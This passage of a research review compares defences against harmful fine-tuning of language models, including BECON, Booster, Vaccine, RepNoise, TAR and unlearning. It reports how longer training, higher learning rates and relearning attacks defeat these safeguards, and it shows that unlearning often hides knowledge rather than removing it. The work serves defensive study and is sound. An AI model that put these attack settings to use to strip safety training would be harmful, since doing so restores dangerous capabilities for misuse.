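A customer with 1,000 examples needs 63 steps per epoch at a batch size of 16, or 1,260 steps for 20 epochs. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, no weight can move by much more than 0.0126, the number of steps times the learning rate. Multiplying either the learning rate or the number of epochs by five raises this limit to 0.063. The safety training in the BECON experiments took roughly 6,200 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, so its limit was about 3.1, or about 250 times the customer's original limit.

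To compare these figures with the simulated step, suppose LoRA trains a million weights. If each weight changes by $10^{-5}$, the whole step has length $10^{-5} \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.01$. Ten steps in one direction cover the simulated distance of 0.1, as do two steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. Real runs change direction often and spend much of their movement on the benign task. Even so, 1,260 steps of this length (0.01) in unrelated directions would end up about 0.35 from the start. Protection then depends on the harmful loss staying flat beyond the simulated distance, which neither method trains for.

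The choice of optimizer also matters. If a defence shrinks the harmful gradient to a tenth of its size, plain gradient descent takes steps a tenth as long. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so its steps stay about as long as before. On a plateau the loss falls less per step, but AdamW still crosses it at the usual speed. When the data are mostly benign, the larger benign gradients dominate that average and the harmful part of each step stays small, which may be one reason Booster does better against mixed data than against purely harmful data. The tests of changed settings described below all used Adam or AdamW, so this explanation remains untested.

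The same learning rate can also have different effects in different papers. LoRA software usually multiplies the added matrices by a constant, alpha divided by the width of the thin matrices. Nguyen and colleagues used an alpha of 4 and a width of 32, for a constant of one eighth. With an alpha of 32, the same change in the thin matrices would alter the model eight times as much.

### Longer and faster attacks on five defences

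To test BECON, Nguyen and colleagues attacked Llama2-7B with purely harmful data, varying the number of epochs and the learning rate separately. The learning-rate runs evidently lasted five epochs, since their scores at $10^{-5}$ are identical to the five-epoch scores. The third column below gives the number of epochs at $10^{-5}$ that would have the same product of learning rate and steps as each attack. The other columns are harmful scores (%) from a single random seed.

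| Learning rate | Epochs | Equivalent epochs at $10^{-5}$ | TAR | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 5 | 2.5 | 28.47 | 10.16 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 5 | 5 | 42.63 | 13.02 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 10 | 50.64 | 16.31 | 8.30 | 2.58 | 3.43 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 20 | 20 | 54.51 | 15.74 | 30.04 | 24.32 | 27.47 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 25 | 56.08 | 9.63 | 35.62 | 34.48 | 34.33 |
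| $10^{-5}$ | 50 | 50 | 55.08 | 43.35 | 55.08 | 48.78 | 50.21 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 5 | 50 | 55.79 | 54.51 | 54.36 | 49.07 | 47.93 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 75 | 75 | 55.79 | 53.51 | 56.94 | 49.21 | 50.50 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 100 | 100 | 54.94 | 55.79 | 59.37 | 51.93 | 52.50 |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 5 | 250 | 54.08 | 52.36 | 55.94 | 55.65 | 54.79 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 5 | 500 | 54.94 | 56.08 | 57.80 | 56.22 | 54.51 |

For Vaccine, Booster and BECON, the product of the learning rate and the number of epochs predicts the harmful score well. Fifty epochs at $10^{-5}$ and five epochs at $10^{-4}$ have the same product, and each defence's scores after the two attacks differ by less than 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. RepNoise fits the pattern less well, but its scores also vary greatly with the random seed.

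BECON's protection weakens quickly as an attacker trains for longer. The model's harmfulness score rises from 3.43 after 10 epochs to 27.47 after 20. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it, which fits their theory.

The low scores at the top of the table are harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a model with plain supervised alignment (SFT). The five-epoch attack may have been too weak to do much damage to any well-aligned model, so the low scores may reflect a weak attack as much as good defences. That would help explain Vaccine's surprisingly low score.

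Nguyen and colleagues also measured safety near the released weights using VISAGE, a score that averages how much safety remains after the weights are moved in sampled directions. BECON scored 31.81 and Booster 18.75, which suggests that BECON stays considerably safer under such changes. Yet the two defences perform almost equally in the table, and Booster has the lower harmful score in five of the six epoch settings. Sampled directions are probably a poor guide here, since an attacker moves the weights in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest.

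### Training every weight

BECON's safety training uses LoRA, but Nguyen and colleagues merge the result into the model's ordinary weights before release, so an attacker can't remove the defence by discarding the LoRA adapter. They also tested the defence against full-parameter fine-tuning, which changes every weight, using 100 harmful examples. The harmful score rose from 0.86 to 4.86 as the learning rate increased from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, and from 0.86 to 5.87 as the number of epochs increased from one to five.

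The test is too mild to support their conclusion that the model remains robust when an attacker updates all its weights. With the usual batch size of 16, five epochs on 100 examples take only 35 steps, and the scores were still rising when the test stopped. The test again lacks an undefended model for comparison. A provider that offers full-parameter tuning would need to test the model against attacks as long as the longest job it permits, and couldn't rely on results from LoRA. Full-parameter results can't be relied on for LoRA either, since TAR trained against full-parameter attacks and was less reliable against LoRA.

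### Where RepNoise fails, and what Antibody adds

For their main RepNoise tests, Rosati and colleagues chose learning rates from the fairly narrow range that made an undefended model harmful but kept its text coherent. After one epoch, the undefended model's average probability of harm was 0.03 at $10^{-5}$, 0.14 at $2\times10^{-5}$ and 0.72 at $4\times10^{-5}$. At $5\times10^{-4}$ its answers were incoherent. In this set-up, a defence that had no effect would still have appeared highly effective if tested only at $10^{-5}$.

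Within the harmful range, RepNoise withstood one-epoch attacks at learning rates up to $10^{-4}$, at least with its published seed, but an attack with 10,000 examples at $3\times10^{-4}$ brought the score to 0.74. With two epochs, attacks with 10,000 examples succeeded from $8\times10^{-5}$ upwards. Two epochs at that rate give the same product of learning rate and epochs as one epoch at $1.6\times10^{-4}$. Either a second pass over the same data does more damage than this product implies, or the defence fails in one epoch at some rate between $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$. Rosati and colleagues report no results between those two rates.

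The paper is also inconsistent about one seed. According to the appendix text, seed 17 resists up to three epochs at $8\times10^{-5}$, but a table in the same appendix lists a score of 0.77 for it after what appears to be a single epoch. A provider therefore can't take a safe limit for RepNoise from the paper and would have to measure one for its own model.

A defence applied during the customer's training can considerably widen the range of settings that stay safe. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models on GSM8K data with a harmful ratio of 0.2. Booster's harmful score rose strongly between 10 and 100 epochs, while Antibody's stayed below 10%. Booster also became much less safe as the learning rate increased, whereas Antibody's score began to rise significantly only at $10^{-4}$, ten times the standard rate. Antibody gives suspicious examples less weight at every step, so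 harmful updates don't simply accumulate over a longer run.

### Tasks that need stronger training

Keeping the learning rate low would be an easy solution if it had no downside for customers. Huang and colleagues tested whether it does for *Antidote*, training Llama2-7B for 20 epochs at each rate on 5,000 GSM8K examples with a harmful ratio of 0.2, or 1,000 harmful examples.

| Learning rate | Harmful score, SFT (%) | Harmful score, Vaccine (%) | Harmful score, RepNoise (%) | Accuracy, SFT (%) | Accuracy, Vaccine (%) | Accuracy, RepNoise (%) |
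|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 52.8 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 70.3 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 80.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 77.8 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 23.5 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 79.8 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 23.3 | 25.8 | 24.7 |

Vaccine's advantage over SFT is 6.3 points at the lowest learning rate, 4.3 at the next, and almost zero at $10^{-5}$. But accuracy reaches its normal level only at $10^{-5}$, so at the rates where Vaccine helps, the customer's model has learned much less mathematics.

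A cap on the learning rate works only if the model learns the benign task before the harmful one, and here it doesn't. Between learning rates of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, the Vaccine model's harmful score rises by 32.9 points and its accuracy by 23.7. At $10^{-6}$, 59% of the rise in harmfulness has already occurred but only 38% of the rise in accuracy, so a cap there would hold back an honest customer more than a malicious one.

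Huang and colleagues also varied the number of epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. After one epoch, the harmful score was 76.5 with SFT and 75.8 with Vaccine, so Vaccine had already failed before any longer training. The SFT model's accuracy was 21.0% after one epoch and 26.5% after ten. A customer might accept that loss of accuracy, but limiting training to one epoch wouldn't have made the model safe. In a separate test at $10^{-5}$, Huang and colleagues report that harmful scores tended to rise with the number of epochs for both alignment-stage and fine-tuning-stage defences.

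These experiments are a hard test for the defences. Even at the lowest learning rate, every model was unsafe on about half of the test prompts, and the data contained five to ten times as many harmful examples as in most of the Booster experiments. Huang and colleagues also didn't include Booster. Booster and BECON did protect models on GSM8K at $10^{-5}$ without lowering accuracy, so a low learning rate still allows useful learning for some tasks and defences. But on general instructions, Booster barely helped after 100 epochs.

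### What customers can choose and what a provider can cap

Hosted services differ in how much control they give customers. OpenAI's fine-tuning interface has let customers set the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate, while the company decides the underlying rate and the rest of the method. Customers of Tinker and Together AI's post-training service write the training loop themselves, so they normally decide how many steps to take and how large each step is.

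A provider of the first kind can fix the optimizer and the LoRA settings, and limit the rest. Limiting each setting separately isn't enough, because their effects multiply. Suppose the provider allows up to 20 epochs, a batch size as low as 4 and a learning rate of up to twice the default of $10^{-5}$. With 1,000 examples, a customer can then run 5,000 steps at $2\times10^{-5}$, so the number of steps times the learning rate is 0.1. That product was 0.0126 for the job with default settings, so the customer can train about eight times as far while staying within every limit.

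A limit on the product itself would be more reliable. If the service allows training to continue from an earlier result, the limit should cover all of a customer's jobs together. It would most restrict customers with large datasets, because at a fixed learning rate and batch size, five times as many examples need five times as many steps for the same number of epochs. The provider could give these customers fewer epochs, or let them exceed the limit after checking their data and the finished model more closely.

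### Whether fixed settings should count as part of the defence

A fine-tuning service already decides most of the details of training, so a defence's need for a low learning rate can be seen as an ordinary operating requirement. Nguyen and colleagues take this position in the threat model for *Antibody*, where the provider has "full control over the fine-tuning process". An attack that uses a learning rate no customer can select is then irrelevant to that provider, even if the defence fails against it.

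Huang and colleagues take the opposite view in *Antidote*. They argue that some tasks need a large learning rate and many epochs, so defences that work only when these values are small are too limited for general use. Li and colleagues likewise list making defences work across different configurations as one of the main open problems. Nguyen and colleagues, who also propose BECON for released weights, require it to protect the model even when "an attacker can control the fine-tuning hyperparameters", such as the learning rate and number of epochs.

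Antidote, Huang and colleagues' alternative, is less sensitive to these settings, but it isn't safe either. After the customer's training, it finds the weights that matter most for harmful answers and sets them to zero. On GSM8K, its harmful score stayed between 61.8 and 68.8 as the learning rate rose from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$, its accuracy was 17.5%, compared with 23.1% for SFT. Applying Vaccine during alignment lowered Antidote's average harmful score on SST2 from 63.4 to 61.0, so Vaccine still helped a little at a learning rate where it had failed on its own.

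For a conventional fine-tuning service, fixed settings seem a legitimate part of the defence, provided that customers' tasks still work and the provider tests the strongest training it permits. Services that hand over the training loop can't rely on fixed settings, and neither can developers who release their weights. Even a provider that can fix the settings should compare the immunized model with an ordinary aligned model under the same limits. In the *Antidote* experiments, lowering the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$ reduced the SFT model's harmful score by 27.3 points, while Vaccine reduced it by at most 6.3 points at any one rate.

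## Removing information or obstructing training: how the two strategies compare

Longer training or a higher learning rate defeated most of the defences described so far. Whether another defence could do better depends partly on what it changes in the model. Information removal tries to delete harmful knowledge, so that an attacker has to reteach it with new data. Optimization obstruction leaves the knowledge in place and makes the training that would bring it out slow, unstable or compute-intensive.

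### What counts as removal

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success by asking what the weights would look like if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949, and a developer in that world trained a model and applied the same unlearning method. If the method truly removes the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from. In symbols,

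$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $\theta$ denotes the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning method, $Y$ the correct answer and $I$ mutual information.

RepNoise's definition is weaker because Rosati and colleagues apply it only to the hidden states, not to the weights. A model could store the date in its weights but have one layer that blanks the hidden states whenever someone asks for it. The hidden states would then contain no information about the date, but retraining that layer would recover the date.

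Pure obstruction aims only to raise $t_\phi$, the number of training steps before the model passes the harm threshold. Rosati and colleagues, in their later paper on convergence rates, start from a standard result for gradient descent. With a suitable learning rate, the gradient is guaranteed to shrink to length $\epsilon$ at some point within about

$$k = \left(\frac{L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

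steps. Here $L$ is a limit on the curvature, $\theta_0$ the released weights and $\theta_*$ the weights the attacker wants. Doubling either the curvature limit or the distance between the two sets of weights quadruples $k$, although an attacker may need fewer steps than the guarantee allows. Rosati and colleagues see little hope in increasing the distance, because a pre-trained model already starts close to good solutions for most tasks. Real removal would presumably increase it, since a model that never learned the material has further to go.

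### Sorting the methods

Researchers don't agree on how to group these methods. Li and colleagues separate Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster, which make alignment more robust, from RepNoise, which aims to eliminate harmful representations. Nguyen and colleagues put CTRAP in the same group as RepNoise. The table below groups the methods by what each tries to change, which isn't always what it achieves.

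| Method | What it tries to change | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, T-Vaccine, OASIS | How well refusals survive shifts in the hidden states | Obstruction |
| Booster, Antibody's alignment stage | The slope of the harmful loss | Obstruction |
| Condition-number methods, spectral lock | The curvature of the loss | Obstruction |
| BECON | Both slope and curvature | Obstruction |
| CLAMP | How far harmful training can move the weights | Obstruction |
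| TAR for refusals | Whether refusals survive simulated attacks | Obstruction |
| TAR for dangerous knowledge | Unlearning first, then resistance to simulated attacks | Mixed |
| RepNoise | Harmful information in the hidden states | Mixed, aimed at removal |
| CTRAP, SDD | General ability after harmful tuning | Obstruction by penalty |
| SEAM | The same, plus a higher harmful loss at every layer | Obstruction by penalty, partly mixed |

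RepNoise is a mixed case because its theory also relies on large gradients along the attacker's path, which relate to how hard training is rather than to what knowledge is missing. Methods that deliberately cause collapse belong with obstruction because they penalise harmful training without needing to erase anything. Vaccine fits its group least well because it strengthens refusals and affects the speed of harmful training only indirectly.

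### What each strategy predicts

If a defence removes harmful information from a model, an attacker has to supply it. Training on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back, and relearning it should take about as long as in a similar model that never had it, at any learning rate. If the defence only obstructs training, enough steps or a change of settings should restore the harmful behaviour quickly, and the attacker's data may not need to contain that information.

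Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relearned hazardous biology. Each cell gives the number of training steps, with the final accuracy on WMDP's biology questions in brackets. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods.

| Method | Accuracy at release (%) | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 (60.7) | 33 (63.5) | 23 (62.1) | 20 (67.1) |
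| RMU | 25.9 | 510 (55.8) | 40 (62.5) | 30 (63.4) | 23 (65.1) |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 510 (46.8) | 40 (62.9) | 30 (62.7) | 33 (65.0) |
| TAR | 29.0 | 510 (30.7) | 126 (60.9) | 66 (63.8) | 66 (61.8) |

At the lowest learning rate, three of the four methods withstood 510 steps of fine-tuning, apparently the full length of the test. If the number of steps fell in proportion to the rise in learning rate, RepNoise should have lasted at least 100 steps at five times that rate, but it lasted 40. A few dozen steps also seem very few for teaching a model expert biology from scratch. Both observations suggest that the knowledge was still in the model.

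### Why a failed attack doesn't prove removal

A failed attack doesn't prove that information has been removed, because a different attack may still recover it. The first release of TAR seemed to do no better than random guessing on hazardous biology questions until Qi and colleagues changed the prompt format. Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of fine-tuning steps a model takes to relearn means little without a baseline, and that some defences slow fine-tuning on purpose, so a model can relearn slowly while still retaining all the information.

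The natural baseline is a model that never had the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so the bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

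This is strong evidence that even perfect behaviour doesn't show what the weights contain. The models had only about 100 million weights, but it's hard to see why a larger model would be easier to judge by its outputs.

The RepNoise experiments include a rough version of the same control. Rosati and colleagues trained a network with random weights, which contained no learned information, on 10,000 harmful examples. At the lowest learning rate, its harmful score was 0.86, compared with 0.12 for the RepNoise model. They don't consider this a useful control, because the random network just learns to imitate harmful text. Still, it shows that a lack of information alone doesn't keep the score low. If RepNoise had only removed information, its model should have been no harder to train than the random network, so something else must have held the training back in that run.

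A defended model may still have harmful knowledge even if it relearns that knowledge as slowly as a control model that never had it. Retained knowledge speeds up relearning and obstruction slows it down, so the two effects could cancel. Suppose both models need 5,000 steps at one learning rate, but at five times that rate the control needs 1,000 and the defended model only 100. The match at the lower rate was a coincidence, and the defended model had probably kept the knowledge. Testers therefore need to compare the models across a range of settings.

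Deeb and Roger avoid timing altogether. They unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest. Learning the dates of 628 events can't teach a model the dates of 157 others, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold dates. Their measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

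For three unlearning methods applied to facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88%, so most of the information had been hidden rather than removed. A separate test used invented people with random years of birth to check that the facts were independent. A model with no earlier training on these people scored at most 31.2% on the held-out questions after training on the others, not far above guessing.

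They also applied the test to a model that RepNoise's designers supplied. After a wide search over learning rates and epoch counts, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model. This result is more direct evidence against erasure than RepNoise's probe studies are for it.

The test can show that information remains in the network, but it can't confirm that the information has been removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming can't easily be divided into pieces that teach nothing about each other.

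### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the pre-training data comes closest to guaranteed removal, because the model never sees most of the unwanted material. Although filtering happens before alignment, it gives an idea of what removal can achieve. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to hazardous biology. Its stricter filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, and it found no loss of ability on unrelated tests.

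They then trained the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text for about 10,000 steps, using both LoRA and full-parameter tuning. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training defences had. Training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores on hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text. Both results are what we would expect if filtering had removed the information.

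Filtering didn't stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking did, but none of the tested defences worked against fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model's extra help may be limited.

Even the resistance to fine-tuning is modest in absolute terms. The researchers acknowledge that someone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker avoids that expense if they can use other data to recover an obstructed model's knowledge.

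The advantage of filtering over unlearning also varies between studies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Among models with 1.8 billion weights, one trained with individual medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one unlearned with RMU. But a model trained with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many as the unlearned model, a much smaller gap than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different unlearning methods and measures, so the size of filtering's advantage remains uncertain.

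The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models. Its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. A high loss on harmful data at release is therefore weak evidence that the information was removed, as the Booster experiments also suggested.

A developer with a finished model can't filter its past training data, but distillation might achieve something similar. Lee and colleagues first unlearn the unwanted material, then damage the model's weights with noise:

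$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ its scale and $\alpha$ the degree of damage. Finally, they train the damaged model to copy the outputs of the undamaged one. This restores the unlearned model's behaviour, but much of the knowledge hidden in the old weights is lost. On the Korean and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much compute. It still needs far more compute than an alignment-stage defence, which usually takes a few hours.

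### Adding obstruction to unlearning

A developer can also combine the two strategies. Nguyen and colleagues added BECON's plateau and curvature terms to NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model away from unwanted answers. They tested the combination on Zephyr-7B, with hazardous biology as the knowledge to remove, and measured unlearning effectiveness as one minus accuracy on the WMDP questions. On this measure, a model that only guesses would score about 0.75.

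| Relearning attack | NPO | NPO with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Three epochs | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 60 examples | 0.37 | 0.64 |

After three epochs, the combined model still did no better than guessing, while the model with NPO alone answered about half the questions correctly. This suggests that the strategies can work together, though NPO may not have removed much. In the relearning tests by Rosati and colleagues, a Llama model protected by NPO recovered in about 40 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. BECON may therefore have been keeping the model from recovering knowledge that NPO had only hidden, and its protection against harmful tuning fades with longer training. The attack with 60 examples was also far smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

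Combining filtering with circuit breaking better tests whether a second defence adds to genuine removal. In *Deep Ignorance*, the combination improved resistance to prompts containing worked examples and to direct manipulation of the model's hidden states. It helped only slightly, if at all, against fine-tuning, which filtering alone already resisted well.

### Knowing an answer and refusing to give it

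Removal targets a model's ability to fulfil a harmful request rather than its tendency to refuse. It suits narrow technical knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but suits broader harms much less well. For example, a model that can write a persuasive letter and has learned what frightens people can write a threatening letter, and removing any single fact wouldn't prevent this. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal hardly applies to such cases because it covers only questions whose answers can't practically be guessed.

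The evidence from filtering fits this division. *Deep Ignorance* discusses two earlier studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text from pre-training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers tested versions of one of these models and found that the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones either. They suggest that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring precise knowledge but not general tendencies such as toxicity, and that a model may need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it.

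Removing knowledge doesn't have to make refusals harder to teach. After refusal training, the models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they didn't refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The model trained with whole medical documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can learn to refuse a filtered subject by recognising unfamiliar words. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because toxic text often uses familiar words in a harmful way.

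Obstruction makes the most sense for a fine-tuning service. Most of the harms used to test it, such as abuse, violence and invasion of privacy, draw on ordinary knowledge, so there is little information to remove. The provider can apply the defence to an existing model and limit how long customers train, and legitimate users keep access to sensitive but useful knowledge. Deeb and Roger themselves say that removal may be stricter than safety requires, because making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient.

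For released weights, I expect removal to be worth its drawbacks mainly where a small body of knowledge could help someone cause mass casualties. An attacker can change the optimizer or rearrange the network to get around the limits that spectral methods impose, but neither change supplies missing facts. A provider that hosts its own model could also use removal. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving trusted users' models access to a database of the filtered material, so the models could use it in context without having it in their weights.
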